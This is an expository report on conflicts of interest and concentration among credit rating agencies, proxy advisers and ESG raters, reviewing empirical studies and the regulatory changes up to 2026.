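Rating shopping is a less likely explanation here than it was for mortgage securities. Moody's and S&P rated essentially all public corporate bonds in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid, so a company could not suppress a bad rating by going to another agency. Fitch also did not seem to grow fastest in booming industries, since its market share had no consistent relation to an industry's borrowing or profits. Companies' accounts predicted defaults at least as well where Fitch's share was high, so defaults there were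 not simply harder to foresee.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the result and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved features of industries. For example, an industry might become safer in ways that accounts do not record, which could both raise its ratings and attract Fitch. The dispute is hard to settle because Fitch's presence in each industry was not random. Becker and Milbourn tried to avoid this problem by predicting Fitch's later growth from its 1995 market shares alone, but industries where Fitch started small may also have differed in other ways.

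Evidence from other markets suggests that the effect of competition depends on which agency enters. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of national governments from 2000 to 2016, found that ratings by S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS did. Becker and Milbourn also cite research finding that insurers' ratings became more informative when S&P began to compete with A.M. Best, until then the only agency in that market. A second agency may add a great deal to a market that had only one, while a third may mostly add pressure on fees.

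### When investors pay

Until the early 1970s, rating agencies mostly charged the people who read their ratings. Becker and Milbourn note that agencies switched to charging issuers around the time that cheap photocopying spread, making it easy for investors to share a rating that only one of them had bought.

Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, but S&P went on charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds before and after S&P switched. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower on average. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated among bonds that would bring in larger fees or came from weaker borrowers.

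S&P may have been too strict before 1974, so its higher ratings afterwards could have been a correction. But a general correction would not obviously favour the bonds on which S&P had most to earn, so the pattern points to a conflict of interest. The study's design is also stronger than a comparison of different companies, because it compares S&P's rating of each bond with Moody's rating of the same bond at the same time.

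Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, studied a later rival, Egan-Jones, when investors paid for its ratings. After Egan-Jones started covering a company, S&P's ratings of that company responded more closely to its credit risk, and investors learned more from changes in them. Becker and Milbourn found the opposite when Fitch, which charged issuers, gained market share. A rival that earns nothing from issuers can expose an incumbent's poor ratings without tempting it to compete on leniency. However, Egan-Jones did not choose companies at random. It may have added companies that were already attracting attention, which S&P would have followed more closely anyway.

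Investors do not always want strict ratings either. Becker and Milbourn point out that someone who already owns a bond may prefer a high rating to an accurate one. An insurer has a particularly strong reason to prefer a high rating if its capital requirement depends on it.

### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American financial reform after the crash, required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. The SEC was still removing them in 2023.

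The instruction did not cover insurance, which American states regulate. The states' common body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), has its own analysts, the Securities Valuation Office. But under a rule the NAIC adopted in 2004, insurers do not have to submit bonds that a recognised agency has rated to this office. The agency's rating converts directly into the official risk grade that determines how much capital the insurer must hold.

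Private rules have also preserved much of the old reliance on the three large agencies. Sibthorpe gives the example of CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the United States, which accepts only their ratings in several of its investment programmes. The Federal Reserve did the same when it first offered to buy corporate debt during the pandemic, ten years after Dodd-Frank.

The act also strengthened supervision. The SEC examines the agencies and must publish a yearly summary of its main findings, how agencies responded to serious deficiencies, and whether they acted on earlier recommendations, according to a staff report (SEC, 2025). Carrier Management (2013), a trade publication, reported that early examinations found one of the three largest agencies and five smaller ones had not followed their own rating methods. Four of the smaller agencies had failed to separate their analysts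 from their sales staff. The SEC did not name any of them, so investors could not tell which of the largest agencies was at fault, and the finding could do little to that agency's reputation.

The reform of liability had less effect. Under American securities law, investors can sue an expert over a misleading opinion that the expert agreed to have included in the official documents for a new security. Dodd-Frank repealed the rating agencies' long-standing exemption from this rule, and in July 2010 the agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include their ratings. SEC rules at the time required documents for publicly offered asset-backed securities to disclose any rating on which the sale depended, so issuers could not lawfully make those sales without the agencies' consent. Within days SEC staff told Ford's finance company that they would not act against it if it left the ratings out,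 and they later extended this relief indefinitely. The repeal remained law, but the liability did not apply to ratings left out of the documents.

The SEC also reported to Congress in 2012 on a proposal to assign agencies to structured deals instead of letting issuers choose, but never adopted it.

### Private ratings for insurers

Private credit (loans that funds and insurers make to companies outside the public bond market) is now the hardest test of these reforms. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) puts the market at $1.8 trillion. Many of the loans carry *private letter ratings*, which an agency discloses only to the issuer and a few investors. These ratings still help determine how much capital an insurer must hold, but outsiders can't compare them with the borrower's accounts or with another agency's view.

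Insurers have quickly taken up private letter ratings. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) reports that these ratings made up 3,879 of the 15,549 securities filings that the NAIC reviewed in 2023 (25%) and 8,229 of 19,443 in 2024 (42%). It cites an SEC estimate that small and medium-sized agencies, such as Egan-Jones, KBRA and Morningstar DBRS, issue more than 80% of the private ratings that insurers use. Institutional Investor reported International Monetary Fund figures showing that the three large agencies rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by specialised firms rose from roughly 2,000 to 7,000.

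In 2024 the NAIC published a study of 109 securities that its own analysts had graded and that moved to a private letter rating in 2023. About 97% of them received a better grade, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). The average improvement was 2.74 notches. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* adds that it was 3.01 notches for small agencies and 1.9 for large ones, and that 17 securities moved from high yield, the riskier category, to investment grade.

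Fitch cited the figures in a report that warned insurers about private ratings from smaller agencies. KBRA replied that the NAIC had retracted the study, which it had done by May 2025, and that the study covered 109 of the 8,152 securities with private ratings, or 1.3%. Fitch answered that NAIC work published in 2022 had reached similar conclusions, and said it would update its analysis if the NAIC provided new information. Both companies sell private ratings, so each had a commercial interest in the outcome.

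Selection bias is a more serious weakness of the sample than its size. An insurer has most reason to replace an official grade with a private rating when the private rating is higher, so securities that switched would show large improvements even if agencies were no more lenient than the NAIC on average. The study is therefore better evidence of rating shopping than of how much the typical private rating is inflated. It also used the NAIC's grades as the standard and did not check which securities later failed.

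According to Private Equity Wire's summary of *Rating Without Market Discipline*, a Columbia Business School paper, privately rated bonds held by American life insurers were more likely than publicly rated bonds with similar official grades to become impaired, meaning that the insurer no longer expected full repayment. Insurers also had to hold less capital against the privately rated bonds. In its reply, *Private Credit* (2026), the rating agency KBRA acknowledged that the study raised legitimate questions but objected that its main conclusions rested on assumptions that went beyond the data.

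KBRA also says that the same staff use the same methods for its private and public ratings, which would remove one possible cause of inflated ratings. It says its private ratings of structured securities have been more stable, scoring 97.7% on its own stability measure. This is weaker evidence, because a rating can stay the same while the borrower's credit worsens, and fewer outsiders see a private rating and can notice.

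In August 2024 the NAIC gave its analysts the power to challenge agency ratings, but the planned January 2026 start has been delayed, according to KBRA's *Private Credit* commentary on the new process. The analysts will request documents, make their own assessment and discuss it with the insurer. A rating must differ from their own grade by at least three notches before they can ask to disregard it for capital purposes, according to the NAIC. The average gap in the withdrawn study was 2.74 notches, slightly below that threshold.

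### Egan-Jones and the 10% rule

Since 2007 the SEC has barred an agency from issuing or maintaining a rating requested by a client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous financial year. The SEC reasoned that an agency would find it hard to stay impartial if one client could take away so much of its income. The rules permit many other conflicts of interest if the agency discloses and manages them.

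The rule restricts small agencies much more than large ones. An agency with $20 million in revenue reaches the limit when a client pays it $2 million, whereas one with $2 billion could accept almost $200 million. The SEC has sometimes relaxed the rule to help newcomers. In 2011 and 2012 it gave temporary exemptions to KBRA and a Morningstar agency. Both were moving from charging subscribers to charging issuers, and both depended on a few banks that arranged commercial mortgage deals. The SEC extended each exemption twice, saying the agencies needed time to find more clients.

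Egan-Jones asked for similar treatment in December 2025. An insurance company had requested so many extra ratings before the end of the year that its fees would pass 10% of the agency's revenue. Egan-Jones called the insurer's request unusual and argued that an exemption would promote competition and better ratings. The SEC (2026) refused on 23 March. Egan-Jones had been subject to the rule since 2007, and in 2022 it had settled an SEC case over breaking the rule, without admitting or denying the findings. Its business was also already diverse. The SEC added that if the insurer's request was as unusual as Egan-Jones said, the rule would not hold back the agency's normal growth.

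In its order, the SEC also distinguished private ratings from the commercial mortgage ratings for which KBRA and Morningstar had received exemptions. Those agencies published their ratings, and deals commonly carried more than one. Egan-Jones usually gives its private ratings only to the client, so other investors cannot notice if it becomes lenient towards a valuable client. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reported that the agency publicly criticised the decision. In August the SEC also declined to register Egan-Jones to rate asset-backed and government securities. Egan-Jones (2026) said it had sought those registrations at clients' request and expected to be able to address any concerns.

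The 10% rule limits dependence on one client, but not on a group of clients with the same interests. An agency could earn all its revenue from 20 insurers that each pay 5%, and all of them might prefer ratings that let them hold less capital.

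## Proxy advisers and shareholder votes

Proxy advisers tell investors how to vote at companies' annual meetings. They sell their recommendations mainly to investors, so they largely avoid the conflict of interest that arises in credit rating when issuers pay for their own ratings. But their market is even more concentrated than credit rating. *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2016) puts the market share of Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), founded in 1985, at 61% and that of Glass Lewis, founded in 2003, at 36%. The small rating agency Egan-Jones also sells voting advice, but *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal, 2013) lists it among the entrants that never won a meaningful share.

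### From a guideline to thousands of votes

Shareholders vote on directors, executive pay and mergers. Most vote by proxy, sending in their votes instead of attending the meeting. Mutual funds, pension funds and other institutions own 70% of the shares in American public companies and vote 91% of them, according to *The Big Thumb on the Scale* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018). Individuals own the other 30% and vote only 29% of their shares. Institutions therefore cast about 88% of all votes.

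A fund that owns shares in thousands of companies has little reason to study each ballot. In Larcker and colleagues' sample, the median institutional holding was 0.03% of a company. If such a fund's research raised the company's value by $1 million, the fund would gain $300. But it can't ignore the ballot, because it has a legal duty to vote in its clients' interests. In 2003 the SEC made mutual funds disclose their votes and voting policies, and indicated that a fund could avoid suspicion of a conflict of interest by following an independent adviser's policy. No rule requires a fund to hire an adviser, but following one gives it a cheap legal defence.

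ISS publishes guidelines, and its analysts apply them to each company's documents. Its method is easiest to follow for *say-on-pay*, the advisory vote on executive pay that the Dodd-Frank Act made mandatory for most American public companies from 2011. That year ISS first compared each company's total shareholder return (share price changes plus dividends) with the industry median over one year and over three, and looked much harder at the pay plans of companies that fell below both. It then rated its concern as low, medium or high in five areas, such as severance terms. Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch (2013), in *Shareholder Votes and Proxy Advisors*, studied the advisers' reports on 1,275 companies and found that ISS opposed every plan with a high-concern rating and almost no others. Glass Lewis graded the match between pay and performance from A to F on a curve, and gave an F to the tenth of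 companies with the widest gap.

An adviser's online voting platform can fill in a client's ballot according to the guidelines the client has chosen and submit it unless the client intervenes, a practice that critics call robo-voting. Larcker and colleagues name six fund managers, including Dimensional and Wells Fargo, that voted with ISS more than 99% of the time. A fund that approved every pay plan would have agreed with ISS on about 87% of them, so agreement above 99% means these managers followed ISS on nearly all its objections too.

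Glass Lewis did not publish its recommendations, so Larcker and colleagues inferred them from the votes of four fund managers that said they followed its advice on pay. Across more than 1,800 companies, the four managers' votes differed in only six cases.

### How many votes an adviser moves

In Ertimur and colleagues' sample, an average of 34.9% of votes went against a pay plan when ISS opposed it and 6.4% when ISS supported it. After controlling for pay, performance, ownership and Glass Lewis's view, ISS opposition was associated with 24.8 percentage points more dissent, and Glass Lewis opposition with 12.9 points more. Individual shareholders, who seldom see the reports, hardly respond. Larcker and Tayan (2024), in *Seven Questions about Proxy Advisors*, cite a study in which ISS opposition was associated with a 51% difference in support among institutions and a 2% difference among individuals.

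ISS has argued that such figures do not prove influence. A bad pay plan would lose votes even if ISS did not exist, and ISS consults investors when it writes its guidelines, so its recommendations partly reflect what investors already want.

Ertimur and colleagues estimated ISS's minimum influence by comparing large and small institutional shareholders. When ISS opposed a plan, dissent rose by 24.5% of the shares held by institutions with large stakes and by 34.4% of those held by smaller institutional investors. If all large holders do their own research, and small holders who do research reach the same conclusions on average, the difference of about 10 percentage points comes from small holders who follow ISS without doing research. Small holders owned 57.5% of the average company, so ISS moved at least 5.7% of all votes. If few small holders do research, its true influence could be several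 times larger.

Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, narrowed the range by using the screen that ISS applied in 2010 and 2011. Companies just below the industry median received an in-depth review, while those just above it usually did not. A company's side of the median was close to random because it depended on stock prices on a particular day and on the returns of every other company in the group. The comparison is therefore similar to an experiment in which ISS chose companies for in-depth review at random.

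Companies just below the line had about a 25% chance of a negative recommendation, compared with 10% just above it. On a graph of all companies within 10 points of the line, the chance of a negative recommendation jumped by about 20 points just below it, and average shareholder support fell by about 5. That is one extra negative recommendation for every five companies, so if these recommendations alone lowered the average by 5 points, each must have reduced a company's support by about 25. The formal estimate, from 403 companies within 5 points of the line, was also about 25 points.

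Several checks support this interpretation. Executive pay and Glass Lewis's recommendations were similar on both sides of the line. Support did not drop at the same line in 2012, after ISS had abandoned the screen, or in votes on directors, where ISS had never used it. The main weakness is the small sample. A standard test measures whether a cut-off shifts treatment strongly enough to give a reliable estimate. Researchers usually want a score of at least 10, and this cut-off scored about 4.5. With a band of 7 points or more on each side, the score passed 10 and the estimate hardly changed.

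These results largely answer ISS's objection, at least for companies near the line. Shareholders voted differently on similar pay plans because ISS had examined some of them more closely. A fund may follow ISS because it likes the guidelines, but a fund that read the plans itself would have objected as much to those just above the line as to those just below it. ISS's influence was also greatest where investors had the least reason to do their own research. A negative recommendation lowered support by 41 percentage points at companies whose institutional shareholders were dispersed, and by 21 points where ownership was more concentrated.

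Losing a quarter of the votes rarely defeats a pay plan. Malenko and Shen report that all 1,764 plans that ISS supported passed, and that only 29 of the 256 it opposed failed. Boards still tend to treat dissent above 20% or 30% as a serious warning, so an adviser can change what companies do without changing whether the plan passes.

ISS and Glass Lewis do not seem to copy each other much. They gave the same recommendation on 77% of the pay plans that Ertimur and colleagues studied, but mostly because both approved of ordinary plans. Of the plans that at least one adviser opposed, both opposed only 17.9%. If each had decided independently which plans to oppose, the figure would have been about 8%. The leading credit rating agencies agreed far more closely on mortgage securities.

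Glass Lewis may also have made ISS stricter. Malenko and Malenko cite evidence that Glass Lewis's entry reduced the pro-management bias in ISS's recommendations. Unlike Glass Lewis, which sells to investors, Fitch charged the companies it rated, and its growth may have made credit ratings more generous.

### Pay plans that fit the guidelines

Companies can read advisers' guidelines and change their plans before the vote. *Do ISS Voting Recommendations Create Shareholder Value?* (2011) cites a survey in which 54% of companies said they had adopted or changed a pay policy in the previous three years mainly to meet an adviser's standards. In March 2011 Disney urged shareholders to ignore a negative recommendation from ISS, then removed the feature that had caused it. ISS changed its recommendation the same day.

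These changes help shareholders only if the guidelines describe better pay plans. Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2011) tested this in *Proxy Advisory Firms and Stock Option Exchanges* by studying stock options that had lost their value to employees. An option to buy shares at $50 gives little incentive once the price falls to $20, so companies sometimes replace such options with new options, shares or cash. ISS supported these exchanges only if they met a list of restrictions.

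Share prices rose on average when companies announced the 264 exchanges in the sample, but rose less when the terms were closer to ISS's list. Companies whose terms matched the list most closely also had smaller gains in operating performance, and more of their executives left. Because the companies chose their own terms, those that accepted strict terms may have differed in other ways.

The first compulsory say-on-pay votes allowed a larger test. Larcker and colleagues studied 2,008 companies. They read the 733 filings in which these companies announced pay changes, and no other important news, in the eight months before publishing their 2011 voting documents. About 41% of the filings contained at least one change that the advisers were known to favour, compared with 27% in a sample from earlier years. Such changes were more common at companies that had failed a version of the advisers'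 pay-for-performance test, and at those where more shareholders usually followed ISS. The changes also made a negative recommendation less likely.

After allowing for market movements, the company's share price performed 0.44 percentage points worse on the day of the filing for each pay change the advisers favoured. For the median company in the sample, this is a loss of about $5 million. Other pay changes had no clear effect on the price.

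The most common favoured change was a new award of shares that executives receive only if they meet set targets. ISS and Glass Lewis did not count ordinary stock options as performance-based pay, although options are worth more when the share price rises. A board could therefore improve its assessment by changing the form of an award without strengthening the incentive.

Some companies avoided the vote by meeting before 21 January 2011, when it became mandatory. In the four days before that date, 37 companies met, compared with seven a year earlier. Those that brought their meetings forward were more likely to have failed the pay-for-performance test.

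The price falls do not prove that the guidelines harmed companies. A board may tighten its pay plan because it privately expects a bad year, in which case investors would be reacting to the sign of a bad year and not to the plan. Larcker and colleagues reply that companies adopting performance-based awards have usually done well afterwards. They also found no similar price fall after favoured changes in earlier years, but the difference between the two periods was only marginally significant.

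Ertimur and colleagues studied changes that companies made after the vote. Of 269 companies whose plans ISS had opposed in 2011, 55% reported changing them in response to the vote. ISS had said it would expect a response from companies with more than 30% dissent, and around that level the share of companies making changes jumped from 32% to 72%. Announcing these changes had no measurable effect on share prices. Investors may have expected them, which would explain why the result was milder than the one for changes made before the vote. But neither study found that following the guidelines made companies more valuable.

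However, the advisers did not apply their lists mechanically. Ertimur and colleagues found that ISS supported many plans with features it disliked, and that only one type of provision, in new severance agreements, led automatically to a negative recommendation, accounting for 22 of the 144. Unexpected opposition from ISS also lowered a company's share price, which suggests that investors learned something about the plan. A recommendation can therefore be informative even if companies gain nothing by rewriting their plans to win a better one.

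### How a shared recommendation can replace better research

Malenko and Malenko's model shows how an honest and well-informed adviser can still make votes worse. In the model, investors vote on a proposal that is equally likely to help or harm a company, and they all want the company to do well. Each investor can pay for their own research, buy the adviser's recommendation, do both, or neither.

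Suppose nine investors have equal stakes. Each one's own research gives the right answer 70% of the time, and the adviser is right 75% of the time. If all nine do their own research and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. If all nine follow the adviser, the vote is right 75% of the time, because they all repeat its mistakes. Five followers are enough to let the adviser decide every vote, since five of nine is a majority.

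An investor choosing between the adviser and an independent source has no reason to give extra weight to independence. Her vote matters only when the others are evenly split, and if the others are all either following the adviser or guessing, she cannot infer from a tie whether the adviser is right. She therefore compares the two sources on accuracy alone and, if they cost the same, picks the adviser. The other shareholders get most of the benefit of an independent opinion without paying for it.

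How much harm this does depends on how many investors would have done research without an adviser. If only three of the nine had done any and the other six had abstained, the vote would still have been right 78% of the time, slightly more often than the adviser. If only one had done research, the adviser would improve the vote. Most institutional stakes are so small that many funds would probably do no research, so the model does not show that abolishing advisers would improve votes.

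Malenko and Malenko (2019), the published version, shows that investors may use a very accurate proxy adviser too little, because the adviser makes more money by selling at a high price to only some of them. Lower fees therefore help if the adviser is very accurate, but otherwise they draw more investors away from their own research. Requiring the adviser to reveal more about its methods can also help or harm. To choose the right policy, regulators would need to know how accurate the recommendations are, which is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the company would have fared with a different pay plan.

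### Selling advice to the companies it judges

ISS also has a corporate arm that sells companies advice on governance and executive pay. A company might buy this advice in the hope of gentler treatment, or to learn how to satisfy guidelines written by another part of ISS. Larcker and colleagues found that changes that fitted the guidelines reduced the chance of a negative recommendation, which suggests why companies would pay for the advice.

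ISS responds that a firewall separates its corporate arm from the analysts who write recommendations, and that companies get no preferential treatment for buying its services. Investors are its main customers, so visible favouritism would put most of its business at risk. In 2014, SEC staff issued guidance telling advisers to disclose conflicts of interest to their clients.

ISS opposed 11.3% of pay plans, compared with 21.7% for Glass Lewis. Ertimur and colleagues suggest that the gap may partly reflect ISS's consulting and its greater contact with companies. But companies that take advice may actually change their plans, and the two advisers use different methods, so the gap is not good evidence of favouritism. A better test would compare how ISS treats similar plans from companies that do and do not buy its services.

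An adviser paid only by investors can have a reason to slant its recommendations too. *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (Malenko, Malenko and Spatt, 2021) models an adviser whose recommendations reach everyone but whose detailed reports go only to subscribers. A vote is worth researching only if it might be close. The adviser therefore gains by recommending against the more likely outcome more often than the evidence justifies, which makes the result less certain and the reports more valuable. The reports should stay accurate, because subscribers pay for accuracy.

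### New rules and replacements in 2025 and 2026

Texas and the federal government have recently tried to reduce the advisers' influence. In 2025 Texas passed a law requiring them to disclose when their advice does not rest solely on shareholders' financial interests. ISS and Glass Lewis sued, and in August a federal judge temporarily stopped the state from enforcing the law against them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisers and the Federal Trade Commission to look into possible breaches of competition law. The Justice Department, citing "significant competition concerns", has also withdrawn a 1987 letter in which it said it would not take action against ISS, according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*.

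The SEC has focused on the investors who use the advice. On 2 December 2026 it updated its guidance to give investment managers more alternatives to following an adviser, as EconoTimes reported in *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). Managers and their clients may decline to vote, abstain, copy the proportions in which other shareholders vote (mirror voting) or let the clients decide (pass-through voting). The next day, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, urged managers to rely less on any single source of advice. In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), the SEC also proposed to let state law and company documents govern shareholders' own proposals. If this led to fewer such proposals, investors would need less advice.

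Glass Lewis said in October 2025 that it would stop offering a single standard voting policy in 2027 and move clients to policies that reflect their own views. In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business replaced outside advisers for its American votes with an in-house AI tool called Proxy IQ.

These alternatives do not all add independent judgments. Declining to vote leaves the decision to shareholders who may know more, but gives more weight to company insiders and to investors who still follow an adviser. Mirror voting leaves the percentages unchanged, so it repeats any mistake the other voters make. Pass-through voting brings in more people, but most of them have even less reason than the fund to study a pay plan. Customised policies should produce more varied votes. However, if Glass Lewis gets a fact about a company wrong, clients with different policies could still make the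 same mistake.

In-house research is more promising, although the large managers best able to afford it were already less likely to follow ISS. Small funds account for more of the automatic voting, and AI could help them most by making research cheap enough for a holding of 0.03%. But if many managers give the same company documents to a few similar models, they may again make the same mistakes, as the AI judges Kohli tested tended to do. Mutual funds must disclose how they vote, so researchers can check whether managers that replace their advisers start to disagree more with ISS and with one another.

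## ESG ratings and the index providers that use them

ESG ratings grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, such as carbon emissions, working conditions and the independence of the board. As with proxy advice, the main customers are investors. More than 140 raters were active worldwide by 2022, according to *Peer Groups Matter* (2026), but an estimate quoted in *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (2023) put the market leader MSCI's share at about 31%. The leading ESG raters often disagree about whether a company is above or below average, whereas the three big credit rating agencies gave mortgage securities nearly identical grades.

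*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six prominent ESG ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014: KLD, MSCI, Moody's ESG, Refinitiv, S&P Global and Sustainalytics. The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. The correlation for credit ratings, calculated from an older dataset, was 0.99. A company in Sustainalytics' top 10% could get a below-average score from another rater.

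The raters agreed least on governance, where the average correlation was 0.30. They differed even on facts that anyone can look up, such as whether the chief executive also chaired the board, where the correlation was 0.59. Sustainalytics' and Moody's scores for lobbying were negatively correlated.

Credit raters have an easier task than ESG raters because they all try to predict whether a borrower will default, using accounts that follow mature standards. No comparable event settles whether a company was good for society, and companies have much more freedom over what they report about their social effects. Credit agencies therefore agree partly because their question is clearer, and ESG raters might disagree widely even if each did careful work.

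### Where the disagreement comes from

Berg and colleagues traced the disagreement to three sources. Raters cover different topics (*scope*), assess the same topic with different indicators (*measurement*) and give topics different importance (*weight*). In an invented example, two raters both cover labour practices, but the first looks at staff turnover and the second at lawsuits by employees. Company A keeps its staff but faces many lawsuits, so the first rater can rank it above company B while the second ranks it below.

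| Topic | First rater: A | First rater: B | Weight | Second rater: A | Second rater: B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour practices | 70 | 50 | 60% | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Water use | 60 | 50 | 40% | 60 | 50 | 30% |
| Lobbying | – | – | – | 30 | 60 | 30% |
| Overall | 66 | 50 | | 43 | 57 | |

The first rater puts A ahead by 16 points and the second puts B ahead by 14, a difference of 30 points. Lobbying, which only the second rater covers, accounts for 9 of those points (30%). Weighting each shared topic at the average of the two raters' weights isolates the effect of measurement. The raters' opposite views of labour practices then account for 20 points, and the remaining point comes from the difference in weights.

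Berg and colleagues did the same with real ratings. They sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated the weights that best reproduced each rater's overall scores. On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. Investors who dislike a rater's priorities can reweight its scores, but this would remove little of the disagreement. The same method could show why AI scorecards give the same developer different grades, if their makers publish the scores for each indicator.

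The split depends on how broad the categories are. Staff turnover and lawsuits count as two measurements of labour practices, but someone could reasonably call them separate topics, and the 20 points would then be a difference of scope. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that if they had matched only identical indicators, scope would have explained everything. When they repeated the analysis with an industry body's list of 26 categories, measurement's share rose to 60%. Under a different statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement. Weight played a small part in every version.

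### The rater effect

A rater that scores a company highly in one category tends to score it highly in others, a pattern that Berg and colleagues call the *rater effect*. They found that knowing which company was being rated explained 22% of the variation in category scores, and also knowing which rater had assessed that company raised this to 38%. The increase was about the same, 15 percentage points, after they allowed for each company's strengths in particular categories.

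One possible cause is the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences separate judgments. If a single analyst scores everything about a company, her good opinion of its environmental work may make her more generous about its treatment of staff. But scoring rules can produce the same pattern. Some raters won't give a good score on any question a company leaves blank in their survey, so a company that ignores the survey does badly in many categories at once. The study could not determine which cause matters more.

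A long list of scores from one rater provides less evidence than its length suggests. If the errors in 60 category scores had an average correlation of 0.2, the scores would together provide less evidence than five scores with independent errors.

### From a rating to a share purchase

An index provider publishes a list of shares and the proportion of each that a fund should hold. Funds pay to use the list, then buy the shares on it. An ESG index usually starts with a broad list and excludes companies with low ratings, so a small change in score can determine whether these funds hold a company near the cut-off.

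MSCI, which sells both ratings and indices, scores companies from 0 to 10 and divides the scale into seven equal bands, from CCC to AAA. Suppose an index admits only companies rated A or better, which requires a score of about 5.7. A company that slips from 5.8 to 5.6 drops out. If funds tracking the index hold $10 billion and the company made up 0.5% of it, they must sell $50 million of its shares, even if every other rater scores the company highly. MSCI grades companies against others in their industry, so a company might drop out just because its rivals improved.

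In 2022 S&P removed Tesla from its main American ESG index but kept ExxonMobil. S&P cited Tesla's codes of business conduct and a lack of disclosures, according to Emory Business. *ESG Ratings*, a memo on the episode, notes that other providers treated Tesla differently. Their views did not affect funds that had promised to follow S&P's list.

Funds that choose their own shares may also depend on one rater. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* compared the holdings of American ESG funds with five ratings. MSCI's rating predicted the holdings, and adding the other four did not improve the prediction. On average, these funds owned 13.1% less of a company two years after MSCI downgraded it, and 17.1% more two years after an upgrade. The slow response suggests that managers were mainly keeping within their funds' rules, since a manager who saw a downgrade as news about the business would have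 sold at once.

Shares in downgraded companies also performed 2.37 percentage points worse than expected over the following year. ESG funds probably did not cause this on their own. They typically owned 0.03% of a company, so cutting their holdings by 13.1% would mean selling about 0.004% of its shares. Other investors may have used the same ratings, or MSCI may have downgraded companies that were already in trouble.

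Rating changes that have nothing to do with a company's conduct give stronger evidence that ratings themselves affect investment. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (Kiesel and Schnitzler, 2024) describes how Refinitiv extended its coverage from the thousand largest listed American companies to about three thousand. Many of the newcomers had low scores, which raised the relative scores of the companies it already covered. *Do Mutual Funds Respond to Mechanical Changes in ESG Ratings?* found that ESG funds were more likely to select a company after a mechanical increase in its rating, but funds that already owned the company did not buy more. The rating seems to work as an entry requirement, so the rater whose scores a fund uses to select companies can matter more to a company than its average score across raters.

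### Raters with something else to sell

A rater that sells indices has a financial interest in its own grades. Funds pay more in licence fees as their assets grow, and they attract more money when the shares they hold do well. *ESG ratings of ESG index providers* (Agrawal, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of the same companies by raters that depend heavily on index fees and raters that do not. The index-dependent raters gave higher ESG ratings to companies with better stock returns and to companies they had added to their ESG indices. An earlier version of the paper compared MSCI with Refinitiv. MSCI earned more than 60% of its operating revenue from indices, according to Institutional Investor's *Does an Agency's Index Business Influence Its ESG Ratings?* With so few raters, it is hard to separate the effect of index fees from other differences between them.

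A working paper claims that an internal committee at MSCI overrides the company's model to move ratings closer to competitors' and to avoid changes that would force funds to trade. MSCI (2026) rejected the claim in May 2026, saying the researchers had not accurately reconstructed its scores. If the committee does move ratings closer to competitors', this is the kind of herding that Griffin and colleagues found in credit ratings. Any such herding was still limited in 2014, when MSCI and KLD, which MSCI owned, agreed less with the other raters than those raters did with one another.

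Credit rating creates another conflict of interest. Moody's and S&P each bought an ESG rater in 2019. Li, Lou and Zhang (2024) found in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* that the ESG ratings then favoured existing credit rating clients, and that these inflated ratings were worse at predicting later ESG news. Shared ownership may also influence ratings. According to *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, a company that shares a major shareholder with a rater gets a higher rating from that rater but not from others. Companies whose ratings started out high for this reason later performed worse.

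### More paperwork than changed conduct

Companies respond to ESG ratings, often by producing documents. *ESG Ratings Management* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2024) studied Sustainalytics' monthly scores from 2009 to 2019. When Sustainalytics gave a criterion more weight, companies' scores on it rose in the same month. The effect was strongest for criteria about preparedness, many of which a company can meet by writing a policy.

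If companies had really improved, they should have had fewer scandals or released fewer toxic chemicals. The part of the scores that moved with the weights did not predict fewer damaging news reports over the next year, and it had almost no relation to toxic releases over the next two years. Cornaggia and Cornaggia suspect that companies lobby Sustainalytics, which sends them a draft for comment, but the evidence is indirect. Sustainalytics might instead have changed how it scored a criterion whenever it changed the weight, although that alone would not explain why scores tended to rise.

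Something similar happened after Refinitiv changed its scoring in April 2020. A company that disclosed nothing on a question had previously received half the maximum score for it. Under the new rule it received zero, and the overall scores of 86% of companies fell. Among companies that lost more than 10 points out of 100, the share that had published a sustainability report rose from 40% to more than 80% over the next two years, and the share with a sustainability committee rose from under 40% to 60%. Kiesel and Schnitzler note that these trends had begun before the change, so the new rule may have caused little of the increase.

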